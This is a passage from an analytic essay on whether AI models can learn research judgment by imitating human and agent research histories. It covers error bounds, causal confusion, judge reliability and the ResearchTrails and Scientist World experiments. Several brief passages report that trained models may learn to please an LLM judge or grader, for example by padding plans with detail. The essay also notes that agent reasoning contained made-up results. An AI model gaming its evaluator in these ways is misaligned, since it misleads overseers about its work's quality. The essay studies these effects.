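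They also show that the extra cost grows more slowly when an expert could limit the damage from each mistake. Suppose the copy has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches by itself, and no single mistake adds more than u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Then the extra cost over T decisions is at most uTε. If u is 3 and ε is 1%, the hundred-decision project costs at most 3 more than the expert's. In research, the cost of a mistake varies greatly. A badly chosen learning rate wastes a run, whereas tuning a method on the test data may spoil every result that follows.

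Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to reduce the errors a copying model makes in situations its own actions lead to. An expert demonstrates the task, and a model learns to copy her. The model then does the task itself while the expert writes down what she would have done in every situation it reaches. Her answers are added to the demonstrations, a new model learns from all the data, and the cycle repeats.

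Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program that could easily label situations. In research, the expert would be a senior scientist reading someone else's half-finished project and deciding what she would do next. In theory, the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to T. If it equaled T, a 100-decision project would take 100 rounds and 10,000 such judgments, although DAgger may need far fewer in practice.

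The companies that log their researchers' sessions already collect some examples of the kind DAgger uses. When a researcher interrupts an agent and redirects it, the log records the situation the agent reached and the researcher's correction. But DAgger's expert answers in every situation, while a researcher who doesn't interrupt may approve of what the agent is doing or may not be watching.

A copy could instead ask for help only when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* describes an imitator for settings that never restart. This suits research, where researchers can't recover a spent budget. The imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and consults the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If these underestimates were 50% for repeating the measure and 30% for trying a new one, it would ask the researcher 20% of the time.

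### Is the quadratic bound too gloomy?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that plain cloning has a worse reputation than it deserves. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they show that the gap between expert and copy is at most about

R · log|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward a project can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from, and n is again the number of demonstrated projects. The number of decisions, T, doesn't appear.

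This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who take the error rate ε as given. Longer projects also contain more decisions to learn from, so with n projects of T decisions each, ε can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/(nT). T²ε then grows with T instead of T². If the reward also comes only once, at the end, R stays fixed regardless of project length, and the remaining dependence on T disappears.

The result requires the learner to use the logarithmic penalty given above, which is standard for language models. The set of candidate policies must include the expert's own. A single policy must also govern the whole project, or the number of candidates will grow with T. If the expert's choices are partly random, the gap shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

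Research satisfies some of these conditions. For example, the reward is bounded if a project ends in a single success or failure. But n is the number of projects, which is 599 in ResearchTrails, and the candidates are all the policies a large language model can represent. The hardest condition to meet is that the candidates include the expert's policy, because a policy whose only input is the log cannot reproduce decisions that a researcher based on information outside it.

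### Stopping a run because of a conversation

A laboratory might train 100 language models and accidentally include the test answers in the training data for ten of them. Each time, the engineer who prepared the data realises this halfway through the run and tells the researcher in the corridor, who stops the run and rebuilds the dataset. Nobody logs the conversation, so the log shows 100 healthy-looking runs, ten of which the researcher stopped.

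A model that clones her can't tell which runs to stop, so the best it can do is stop one in ten at random. If it then manages another 100 runs, ten of which again have faulty data, it will stop about ten runs. On average, one of those will have faulty data, and the other nine faulty runs will continue to the end.

After stopping a run, the copy rebuilds the dataset, which may be a worse mistake than stopping. Every stopped run in the log had faulty data, so the copy predicts with certainty that the data are faulty whenever it has stopped a run, even though they are fine nine times out of ten.

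Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use the term "self-delusion" for the error in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the world. In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on her choices, but not told where the prize is, picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the correct probability is still one half.

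In the laboratory, the copy mistakenly uses P(faulty | stop), which is 1, instead of P(faulty | do(stop)), which is 0.1. The *do* means that the copy chose to stop without knowing what the researcher knew. Ortega and colleagues show that a model avoids the delusion if it learns from its observations in the usual way but treats its own past actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about their hidden causes. A corrected copy would still stop one run in ten at random. But it would then assign only a 10% probability to the data being faulty, so it would have a reason to check the data before rebuilding anything.

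To make this correction, developers must know the causal structure, including which log entries are actions and what could have influenced them. A bare commit history contains little of this information. The problem can also affect models that write out their reasons, because a sentence such as "the data are contaminated" becomes part of the history once the model writes it. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers while the customer keeps saying that the menu is tacos.

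The problem shrinks if the observations are detailed enough to reveal the hidden fact. If the log included a sample of the training data, the model might find the leaked answers itself, and the corridor conversation would matter much less. For this kind of failure, recording each project more fully helps more than recording more projects.

### The brake light problem

Extra information can also make a model perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from camera images showing a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's behaviour very well but is useless on the road, because the light stays off until the model brakes.

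*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a different problem from the laboratory's, in which the imitating model has all the expert's inputs but no information about which of them caused her actions.

Research logs can also record an effect of a decision before the decision itself. Suppose researchers who have decided to drop an idea first cancel its booking on the computing cluster, then write the decision in the log a day later. The cancelled booking predicts the logged decision almost perfectly, so the model learns to drop an idea only when somebody has cancelled its booking. When the model works alone, nobody cancels the booking, so it never drops an idea.

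The most common misleading cue for a model that copies decisions is the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies models that learn to repeat the expert's last action, because in most recordings the next action resembles the one before. Research logs have the same pattern. After ten tuning runs, the most likely next step is another tuning run. If 17 of the 20 decisions in a project continue the current line of work and three change it, a model that always predicts continuation is right 85% of the time but misses all three changes of direction, which are the decisions that need judgment.

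Testing the model on unseen recordings doesn't reveal the fault, because the brake light predicts braking in those recordings too. De Haan and colleagues added a marker of the previous action to several simple control tasks and video games, then trained models to copy an expert. The models predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that saw the marker needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never did. In *Pong*, the model that saw the marker predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

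They also cite another group's driving experiment in a realistic video game. A model trained to copy an expert driver predicted the expert's actions better when it saw the car's recent path than when it didn't. Yet with that information it drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. Anyone who reports that a model accurately predicts researchers' decisions therefore still has to show that it makes good decisions when it runs the project.

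As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one model that can work with any subset of the inputs, then finding out which subset matters. One way is to let the model act on different subsets and compare the rewards. Another is to ask the expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions, which took far fewer questions than DAgger. In the cluster example, a researcher would only have to say once or twice that she'd still drop the idea if the booking were in place. The work on copycat agents tackles the previous-action problem using recordings alone, which matters for research because the other two methods require either experiments or experts' time.

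A model can still confuse causes when it learns from people's preferences instead of their actions. *Causal Machine Learning* describes experiments on three robot tasks that trained a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of attempts. The model learned the wrong causes even with many comparisons.

### Outcomes of ideas that nobody tried

So far we have assumed that the researcher is worth copying. We often can't tell from a log whether she is, because it records results only for the options she chose. This is known as the selective labels problem. Similarly, a bank never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid their loans.

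Suppose a group considers 100 ideas in a year, runs 30 of them, and finds that 12 work. This 40% success rate doesn't show whether the group chose well, because nobody knows how many of the other 70 ideas would have worked. If only four would have, the group is excellent at picking ideas, but if 35 would have, it would have done better by choosing at random. The group's log would be the same in both cases, so a model trained to copy it would be the same too.

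The group could find out by running ten of the rejected ideas, chosen at random. If the rejected ideas were as good as the chosen ones, each would have a 40% chance of success, and there would be only about a 5% chance that fewer than two succeeded. That result would therefore be fair evidence that the group's taste is real. Few groups would run this test, because it would add a third to their normal year of experiments.

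This problem is less severe in Kaggle competitions, where thousands of people may work on the same question and one entrant often tries an idea that another rejects. TraceML records scores for many of these attempts, so it can be used to compare choices that a single laboratory would have left untested. The comparison is still imperfect, because the entrant who tried the idea may also have been the better programmer. ResearchTrails hardly ever has a second team to compare, because each team chose its own question.

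Offline reinforcement learning tries to learn a better policy from a fixed log, using the recorded outcomes as well as the choices. But it, too, has no outcomes for the 70 rejected ideas.

### Can a copy do better than the people it copied?

The usual view is that a model can't learn to make better decisions than a researcher just by copying hers. A model that perfectly matched her probabilities would also match her error rate. This limits the quality of each decision, but not the amount of work. A thousand copies of a good researcher, running day and night, would change a laboratory even if none of them ever had a better idea than she did.

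In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to play chess by predicting the moves in recorded games. It sometimes played better than every player in the dataset, so even the limit on quality has exceptions. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling. Temperature controls how a model picks from its predicted options. At a temperature of 1, it picks each option with its predicted probability, and at lower temperatures it increasingly favours the most likely one.

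Sampling at a low temperature can make a model more reliable than the researchers it copies. In an invented example, 100 researchers get a result that looks too good. Sixty check the code for bugs, 25 repeat the run, and 15 write up the result. A model that copies them perfectly checks the code 60% of the time at temperature 1, like the average researcher. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales them to sum to 1, so the model checks the code 97% of the time. If checking is the right response, and each researcher forgets to do it now and then, the model is now more reliable than any of them because the low temperature makes their scattered lapses much rarer.

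Sampling at a low temperature also removes good minority choices. Suppose that writing up the result is the wrong choice, but 70 of the 100 researchers would do it. At a low temperature, the clone would nearly always write it up, so it would do worse than the average researcher it learned from.

Copying recorded decisions works where many experts face recognisably similar situations, make mostly unrelated mistakes, and choose the right action more often than any other. Much routine research work meets these conditions, such as finding bugs, choosing a first learning rate, or deciding whether one run is enough. The conditions don't hold where the whole field shares a bad habit. Most of the winning comparisons that McGreivy and Hakim checked used weak baselines, so a model trained to copy those researchers' decisions and sampled at a low temperature would use a weak baseline almost every time.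 The conditions also don't hold for choosing a new problem, where the situation may never have come up before and the best idea is often one that most people reject.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this averaging out of errors "skill denoising" and name two other ways a model can surpass its sources. With "skill selection", the model follows whichever expert is strongest in each situation. If one researcher in a laboratory is good with data and another is good at keeping training stable, a model that learned from both could use the stronger researcher's habits for each problem. With "skill generalization", the model gains abilities that no single expert had. In the filtering project, it might combine a statistician's test for duplicates with a linguist's knowledge of what garbled text looks like.

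Abreu and colleagues studied these effects with simulated experts who each knew part of a network of facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data help. This gives public records an advantage over private ones. ResearchTrails comes from hundreds of teams with different training and habits. A company's internal logs are more detailed, but colleagues who work closely together and use the same code are likely to make the same mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove shared mistakes.

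### Copying a learner without its ability to learn

Researchers also learn during a long project, and after ten years they think about their field differently. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model can copy what a researcher does at any one time without acquiring the process by which the researcher keeps learning.

Byrnes illustrates this with a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error, starting with random moves and adjusting its parameters until it plays well. He then imagines training a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) to predict the program's moves over a million steps of this improvement, and then freezing the transformer's parameters. He expects that the transformer could imitate the play it has seen, but he doesn't expect it to keep improving for another ten million moves and discover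 strategies that weren't in its training data, as the program itself might if it kept running.

The reason is that the program stores what it learns by changing its parameters millions of times, with each change building on the last. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in the temporary calculations it makes while processing its input. Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could search all possible algorithms and find the one it was imitating. A real transformer can only reach the closest match among the computations it can perform.

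Byrnes thinks longer inputs and written notes wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose developers removed all linear algebra from a model's training data and then gave it a linear algebra textbook to read. A student could work through the book in a few months, because each chapter changes how she understands the next. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to build on the material, because it has to make sense of the whole book afresh, with the same parameters, for every word it produces. He acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment.

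One reader of the essay objected that a model can write down what it has worked out, read it again and build on it. A model that was good at explaining things to itself could in principle develop new ideas this way. Byrnes answers that the notes are like more chapters of a textbook, and that no textbook can explain its later chapters to someone who hasn't absorbed the earlier ones. The objector agreed that current models are bad at explaining things to themselves, but thought further training could improve them.

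Another reader trained a network to imitate a standard rule for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The training games lasted 50 turns, and he reported that the network kept learning sensibly up to turn 100. This suggests that a model can copy a learning process if the process is simple enough. But the rule only requires keeping a few running averages, which is far simpler than what a researcher learns in a year.

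Published experiments on larger tasks are hard to interpret, because a student that improves quickly may have learned the teacher's tricks instead of the teacher's way of learning. To tell these apart, Byrnes suggests stopping the recording while the teacher is still improving and checking whether the student goes on to do better than anything it was shown. He says he has seen no such result.

The best reply is that machine learning research may not require learning this deep. The reader who defended written notes also pointed out that the field already has well-developed concepts from statistics, computer science and earlier machine learning, and that many useful improvements add only a little to them. The invented filtering project supports this. Discovering that the hardest documents were garbled changed the whole direction of the work, but it required no new concept, and a model could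 have recorded it in one line of notes. Byrnes himself believes that someone who had read billions of lines of code could do many day-long programming tasks without learning anything new in his sense.

Developers can also keep training the model on its own recent work. Byrnes doesn't expect this to solve the problem. In a reply to a reader, he writes that a closed system of language models can't come up with useful new concepts and train them into its own parameters. If such a scheme did work, he adds, the learning would come from the retraining, not from imitation. That difference wouldn't matter to a company that wants a better AI researcher.

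His argument probably matters less for a six-month project, which may need no new concepts, than for a career. Sourbut's point that research taste loses value as the field moves on applies most strongly to a copy with frozen parameters. The researchers it learned from in 2026 will have changed their minds about many things by 2028, but the copy will still make the choices they made in 2026 unless it is retrained.

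## Does training on human research histories improve research decisions?

Most of the experiments on copying described so far come from games, driving and robotics. Gong and colleagues tested it on research, using the ResearchTrails trajectories they had extracted from code histories. Their models got better at predicting what researchers did next, but this doesn't show that they got better at research.

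### Guessing the next decision

In each test, a model reads the first one, two or three decisions of an unfamiliar project and predicts the next one. A second language model judges the prediction against what the researchers did. It awards up to two points for the component (the part of the project the decision acts on) and up to two for the operation (such as replacing, extending or comparing), so a perfect match scores 4. Numbers and names don't count towards the score. For example, Gong and colleagues treat increasing the batch size (the amount of data per training step) to 16 or to 32 as the same strategic decision.

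They focused on early decisions because these are the hardest to guess. Once a model has seen about three to five decisions, more history hardly improves its score.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, made the guesses using material from 19 other projects. In some versions of the test, the model's prompt included whole trajectories as examples. In others, it included a "skill", a short document of advice that Opus 5 wrote after studying either the trajectories, the same trajectories in shuffled order, or finished papers. The table shows average scores over three runs on 134 projects, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

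| Help given to the model | 1 prior decision | 2 prior decisions | 3 prior decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.256 | 1.289 | 1.445 |
| All 19 trajectories | 1.328 | 1.316 | 1.373 |
| Two random trajectories | 1.241 | 1.216 | 1.274 |
| The two most relevant trajectories | 1.361 | 1.460 | 1.498 |
| Skill from shuffled trajectories | 1.363 | 1.308 | 1.391 |
| Skill from finished papers | 1.500 | 1.231 | 1.271 |
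| Skill from trajectories | 1.697 | 1.557 | 1.607 |

The skill from trajectories did best with one, two and three prior decisions. On average, it scored 0.290 points higher than no help and 0.286 points higher than the skill from papers. The skill from papers did better than no help with one prior decision but slightly worse with two or three.

The shuffled skill shows where the gain comes from. Opus 5 wrote it from the same decisions, including the abandoned ones, yet it averages 1.354, barely above the 1.330 for no help. On this test, then, a model gains almost nothing from learning which ideas other researchers dropped, and a good deal from learning which kinds of decision tend to follow which. (Advice based on scrambled histories may also be actively misleading, which would make order look more valuable than it is.)

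Advice from other projects helps most when a project has little history of its own. The trajectory skill adds 0.44 points with one prior decision, 0.27 with two and 0.16 with three. If Opus 5 wrote only one document of each kind, some of the differences between skills may also be due to chance variation in the quality of those documents.

### What the best skill says

Gong and colleagues print one such skill in full. Under this skill, the model should list what the project already has, such as a method, data, a way of measuring success and adjustable settings, and then predict that the researchers will fill the most obvious gap. For example, if the project has data but no way of measuring success, the next decision is probably an evaluation. If no rule fits, the model should predict another change to whatever the researchers worked on last.

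This is sensible advice for forecasting but contains little research judgment. The fallback rule is close to the copycat habit of repeating the expert's previous action. The skill also includes an instruction to name an object and an operation and avoid specifics, which suits a score that counts only components and operations.

Gong and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra to extract broader patterns from the trajectories, such as building a small problem to isolate a single cause when several could explain a result. In two simulated conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol first suggested trying a remedy. After reading patterns like these, it suggested finding out which component was at fault, which is closer to what a good supervisor would say. Two examples are too few to show how often the advice helps, and both end before any experiment is run.

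### Training Qwen3-8B

In the next experiment, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to reproduce the next decision in 125 projects. They again gave the model one, two or three prior decisions from each project, which made 375 examples. They trained it for five epochs, or passes through the examples.

On unseen projects, the model's perplexity on the researchers' real decisions fell throughout training, meaning it assigned those decisions higher probability. But the judge's score for the model's own guesses peaked at the third epoch.

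The two measures can diverge because perplexity depends on the probability the model gives the real decision, while the judge scores only the guess the model writes. Suppose the model gives a 40% chance to "test on a second dataset" and 10% to the researchers' real choice, "try other learning rates". More training changes these to 38% and 30%. The penalty for the real choice (its negative log probability) falls from 2.30 to 1.20, a large improvement, but the second dataset is still the most likely option, so the model makes the same guess and gets the same score.

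Another reason is that training penalises the model for every word it fails to predict, including dataset names, numbers and the phrasing of GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the descriptions of the decisions. A model can reduce its penalty a lot by learning that style, but this doesn't raise its score from the judge.

Gong and colleagues therefore continued with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight guesses for each history, the judge scored them, and training made the higher-scoring guesses more likely.

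| Stage | Score from GPT-5.6 Sol | Score from Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.025 | 1.219 |
| After imitation (epoch 3) | 1.199 | 1.333 |
| After reinforcement learning (epoch 10) | 1.510 | 1.637 |

GPT-5.6 Sol also supplied the training rewards, so the model could have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. That is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the gain was similar when Opus 5 was the judge.

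The second stage uses reinforcement learning, but it still rewards the model for making choices that resemble a human's. Because the reward doesn't depend on experimental results, this stage is better described as imitation with a looser definition of a match.

The training experiment also lacks the controls that made the prompting experiment informative. Gong and colleagues compare the trained model with its earlier versions, not with a copy trained on shuffled histories or finished papers, so some of the gain may come from learning what a ResearchTrails entry looks like.

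### How reliable is the judge?

Gong and colleagues tested the judges' consistency by having each score the same 100 predictions repeatedly. The kappa for the total score was 0.72 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.69 for Opus 5, which is good but imperfect agreement.

Gong and colleagues then checked the judges' accuracy. For each of 100 real decisions, Opus 5 wrote a paraphrase, a related decision that should score 2 and an unrelated one that should score 0. Their average scores were 4.00, 2.39 and 0.10 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and 4.00, 2.68 and 0.12 with Opus 5. Both judges clearly separate matches from misses, but they score near misses somewhat too high. The paper reports no comparison with human raters, who might disagree with the models about what counts as the same decision.

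The best average in the prompting experiment, 1.697, is below the 2.39 that the same judge gives to a decision written to be related but wrong. Some guesses were presumably exact and others far off, but the typical guess was not close to what the researchers did.

A prediction can also score 2 while having little in common with what the researchers did. Under the judge's instructions, "replace the tokenizer" earns two points when the researchers actually replaced the optimizer, because both replace something. (A tokenizer splits text into pieces, and an optimizer updates the model's parameters.) "Decrease batch size to 32" earns two points when they increased it to 128, because both concern the batch size. An average gain of 0.29 could therefore reflect better guesses about the type of action without a better understanding of the problem.

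### A good match can be a bad decision

The main weakness is that the score doesn't measure whether the researchers chose well. Gong and colleagues say it is still an open question how to evaluate an arbitrary research decision, and they use similarity to real choices as a substitute.

About 24% of the decisions in ResearchTrails were later superseded or abandoned, but a model that predicts one of them still receives the maximum score of 4. In the Curvature Tuning project, for example, a model that suggested VGG-19 at the right moment would get a 4, although the project later replaced VGG-19 with Swin. A model that suggested Swin immediately could not score higher.

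A model's recommendation can also score badly when it is better than what the researchers did. In the invented filtering project, the researchers tried other measures of difficulty after finding the bug. A recommendation to read the hardest documents at that point might have saved them a month, but it would have scored badly because it didn't match what they did.

The models also had to guess without seeing any results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reconstructed eight projects using the researchers' own annotations and published explanations. In each, a specific result or paper caused the decisive change to the idea. ResearchTrails leaves out such results and papers, so a model trained on it can learn that researchers often revise a method after testing it, but not which test results should make them do so. Models might learn much more from histories that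 include results, which is one reason not to treat these modest scores as the limit of what human records can offer.

### Training on finished papers

Three groups have trained models on finished papers, which are far more plentiful than research histories. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* trains a model to write research plans. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict a paper's key insight from two earlier papers it builds on. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train models to write proposals that resemble papers published later.

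| | Plans | Insights | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads | A research goal and its constraints | Summaries of two earlier papers | A research question and up to five earlier papers |
| Training | Reinforcement learning, with a checklist as the reward | Reinforcement learning, with similarity to the real insight as the reward | Imitation of proposals and reasoning that language models reconstructed from papers |
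| Measure of success | Experts' preferences | A language model's rating of similarity, from 1 to 10 | A language model's rating of similarity to the closest later paper |
| Main result | Experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time | 6.11, or 34% above Gemini 3 Pro | 69.7, up from 63.0 with prompting alone |

The work on research plans has the strongest human evaluation. A language model turned each paper into a goal and a checklist of ten features a good plan should have. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the plans, and a frozen copy graded them against the checklist. For 100 machine learning goals, twenty-five experts then compared plans written before and after training, spending up to 45 minutes on each comparison. They rated the trained model's plans 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. But they usually found the original model's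 plans more feasible, and the trained model's plans tended to be more complicated.

Training for too long was counterproductive. After about 120 steps, the scores given by the frozen copy kept rising, but those given by a stronger model began to diverge from them. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have inflated the frozen copy's scores, so the researchers used the version from step 100.

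They also trained a smaller model to imitate solutions that a language model had summarised from the papers. The share of checklist items it satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, even though they picked the version with the best validation loss (the prediction penalty on examples kept out of training). The model had learned the style of the solutions, down to the same first word, but it began to ignore explicit requirements in the goal. Quality fell as likelihood improved, a stronger divergence than with Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning, using a grader model of the same size, raised the share to 21.7%.

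He-Yueya and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. On their full test set, imitation raised the similarity score from 4.75 to 5.01 (5.05 with added reasoning), while reinforcement learning raised it to 5.97. A 5 or 6 on their scale means the prediction partly overlaps with the real insight but misses at least one core mechanism or gets its assumptions wrong. The task is also easier than it sounds, because a language model that had read the later paper chose which two earlier papers to combine, and that choice is often a large part of the idea.

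In a small human check, two doctoral students rated 60 insights, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the judge's. A separate model from *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained to predict which papers will attract more citations, ranked the trained model's insights above the original model's 68% of the time.

Imitation worked better for Wang and colleagues, perhaps because their examples included reasoning at each stage of the proposal. Their largest model scored 69.7 with this reasoning and 65.1 without it. Experts made 60 comparisons between the model's proposals and human ones derived from real papers. They preferred each kind 25 times and judged the other ten comparisons ties.

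The improvement was mostly in hypotheses and methods. The score for experimental details rose by about one point for the largest model and fell from 55.0 to 51.9 for another. Papers contain little about why researchers chose their experiments, so it makes sense that a model trained on them would learn less about making those choices. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure favours mainstream work, since an original proposal that nobody pursues within the following year gets a low score.

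These studies show that models can learn something about research from papers, which weakens the claim that a shortage of research histories prevents them from learning anything about it. Only the prompting experiment by Gong and colleagues directly compares papers with histories, and its measure, resemblance to later decisions, naturally favors histories.

### Has anyone tested the research itself?

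Wang and colleagues had a coding agent carry out two of their model's proposals, with minor human help. One, a method for choosing between styles of reasoning such as deduction and induction, improved accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 4.17%. The other, a method for merging several trained models into one, also beat the methods they compared it with. So some of the proposals are workable. But both had scored highly on similarity before anyone tested them, and two successes aren't enough to estimate how often the model's other proposals would fail.

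Ratings of research ideas can be unreliable until the ideas have been tested. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared scores for human and AI-generated ideas before and after people carried them out in 43 projects. On a 10-point scale, effectiveness scores fell by 1.9 points for the AI ideas and by less than 0.1 for the human ideas. The AI ideas had scored higher beforehand, but their lead shrank, and on some comparisons the human ideas came out ahead. Li and Chen found a similar weakness in an AI judge that was given only the text of an idea. In ten of 26 pairs, it chose an untested rewrite over the version that the researchers had carried out.

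As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model on human research histories and then measured the results of the research the model chose to do. Studies that measure such results use other methods. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* trains on predicted experimental outcomes, and *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses knowledge from past experiments to predict which new ones will succeed.

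The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could train three copies of a model, one on real histories, one on shuffled histories and one on papers from the same projects. They could give each copy the same research problems and computing budget, and compare the results. The tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn built to measure experimental taste would suit a first comparison, since a model can do well on them without making the same choices as the expert.

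## Can AI agents produce the missing data by doing research themselves?

AI agents that run experiments leave a record of their choices alongside the results, which most human code histories lack. Lu and colleagues, who built Scientist World, trained a small model on material from such records, then had an agent carry out the research the model proposed. This is close to the test that nobody appears to have run with human histories. The trained model proposed better ideas, but the test covered only ten small problems, each with a ready-made score.

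### From a task to a training example

Groups that train on agent traces follow roughly the same loop:

1. Build a task, with a question, data and a program that scores any solution.
2. Let an agent work on it within a limit on time or computing.
3. Save its reasoning, edits, commands and results.
4. Score what it produced.
5. Keep the traces that meet some standard, or weight each one by its score.
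6. Train a model on them.

Suppose an image classifier is right 70% of the time, and four attempts to improve it end at 66%, 70%, 73% and 79%. The simplest approach is to keep the two attempts that improved it and train a model to copy them, which is behaviour cloning with a filter. The model then learns nothing from the other two, although the attempts it copies may include failed experiments.

Offline reinforcement learning can use the bad attempts too. It compares each score with the task average, here 72%, and makes the agent more likely to repeat the choices that led to the 79% and less likely to repeat those that led to the 66%. A low score can be misleading, though, because the agent may have had a good idea but a bug in its code.

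Both methods use a fixed log. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own attempts, including its mistakes, but every round needs new experiments.

### How 1,000 papers became tasks

Lu and colleagues started with nearly 125,000 recent AI papers. A language model rated the opening pages of each for quality, and a closer analysis of 21,354 papers estimated how hard they would be to reproduce. Of these, 8,987 proposed a method with measurable results and looked feasible. Lu and colleagues ranked them by

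u = √[(q/10) × (1 − r/10)]

where q is the paper's quality and r the difficulty of reproducing it, both from 0 to 10. A paper rated 9 for quality and 7 for difficulty gets 0.52, which is lower than the 0.65 for a paper rated 6 and 3. The formula therefore favours research that is cheap to repeat. The final 1,000 papers are a sample from this ranking, balanced by topic.

AI agents then turned each paper into a task without human help. One agent reproduced the main result, often at a smaller scale. Another wrote the problem statement and rules, and prepared two sets of tests, one visible to future agents and one hidden. A third made the task run on any machine, and a fourth audited it. The median paper took 730 agent turns but only 0.4 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour).

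One of the papers shows how to train an image model without normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. The original experiments trained large models for 300 passes through the data. The agents switched to a smaller model and 50 image classes. During the audit, an agent found that the scoring program loaded the model trained with the paper's own method, which would have given away the solution, and fixed the program.

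Later checks sent 37% of the papers back at least one stage. The auditing agents eventually approved all 1,000 tasks, and the reproduced scores were close to the published ones in 99% of cases. But no person reviewed any of the tasks, so these figures depend on AI agents catching each other's mistakes.

### What the 74% figure measures

An agent attempting a task in "improve" mode receives the paper's method and tries to beat it, while an agent in "innovate" mode receives only the problem and has to invent a method. Each attempt can use up to 30 GPU-hours. The agents beat the paper's method in 84% of "improve" attempts and 74% of "innovate" attempts.

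Lu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the 74% as AI surpassing human researchers. The figure comes from ten tasks, chosen because they need little computing. The agents competed against AI-made reproductions of the original methods, often scaled down, although the researchers had designed those methods for the full-sized problem. Any improvement counts as a win, however small, so an equally good method would win about half the time by luck. Some of the models may also have been trained on the papers, which withholding the code wouldn't prevent.

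The scores look fairly sound, because agents improved on the visible tests but did worse than the paper's method on the hidden ones in only 5% to 8% of attempts. Agents that used more computing or took more turns did not score noticeably better.

Each attempt leaves a Git repository with a commit after every turn. On average, the repository contains 35 commits, six revisions of the method, and the logs and scores of 25 experiments. Attempts average 5.4 hours, so the 6,400 recorded hours cover about 1,200 of them, including those that ended worse than they began.

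These traces record decisions more fully than ResearchTrails does, since they show what the agent knew, what it chose and what happened. Like the Kaggle histories, they also reduce the selective labels problem, because several agents attempt the same task.

### Training a small model to propose ideas

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, the same open model that Gong and colleagues used, in two stages. In the first, the model learned to copy 1,000 examples, each pairing a task with the reasoning and final idea from one attempt. The researchers removed made-up results from the reasoning and reworded claims about experiments as conceptual arguments. To reach 1,000 examples, they added 75 rephrased versions of the strongest answers.

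The second stage was offline reinforcement learning on 1,500 ideas that already had scores. For about half of them, the reward was the score on the hidden tests. For the rest, it was that score minus a penalty for doing better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones. These ideas counted half as much in training. The training compared each idea only with others for the same task.

An earlier version of this stage collapsed because it kept lowering the probability of poor ideas, and the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Lu and colleagues fixed this by restricting how far each update could move the model from its first-stage behaviour.

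The training data came from the traces, but the model was never trained on them in full. It learned to go straight from a problem to the idea an agent had settled on after several revisions, without being trained on the 25 experiments in order or on how to respond to a disappointing result. In this way the training resembles learning from finished papers, with the important difference that every idea in the second stage has a measured result.

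To test the model, the researchers took one idea from each of its three versions for ten papers that they had excluded from training. GPT-5.6 Sol then implemented all thirty ideas under the same conditions, so differences in coding skill couldn't affect the comparison. The score for each paper is

FNI = 100 × Σ w_c δ_c / (σ_c b)

Here δ_c is the improvement over the paper's method on metric c, w_c is that metric's weight, and σ_c is how much a reference group of frontier models varied on it. The constant b rescales the result so that the group's average absolute score is 100. A score of 0 means the idea matched the paper's method.

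| Version of Qwen3-8B | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2 | 51.5 |
| After copying | 83.9 | 62.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 106.3 | 89.9 |

The reported 158% gain is the rise in the median, while the mean rose by 75%. With ten papers, the median depends on the two middle scores, so a different idea for one or two papers could change it a lot. It is also unclear from the table which stage helped more, because copying produced most of the gain in the median and reinforcement learning produced most of the gain in the mean.

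None of the thirty runs used a model trained on finished papers or let GPT-5.6 Sol work from its own idea, though both would have been useful comparisons. Even the untrained model's ideas beat the typical paper once GPT-5.6 Sol had implemented them, so the larger model clearly contributes a lot. The result is still encouraging because it was measured by the outcome of real experiments rather than by resemblance to what somebody else did.

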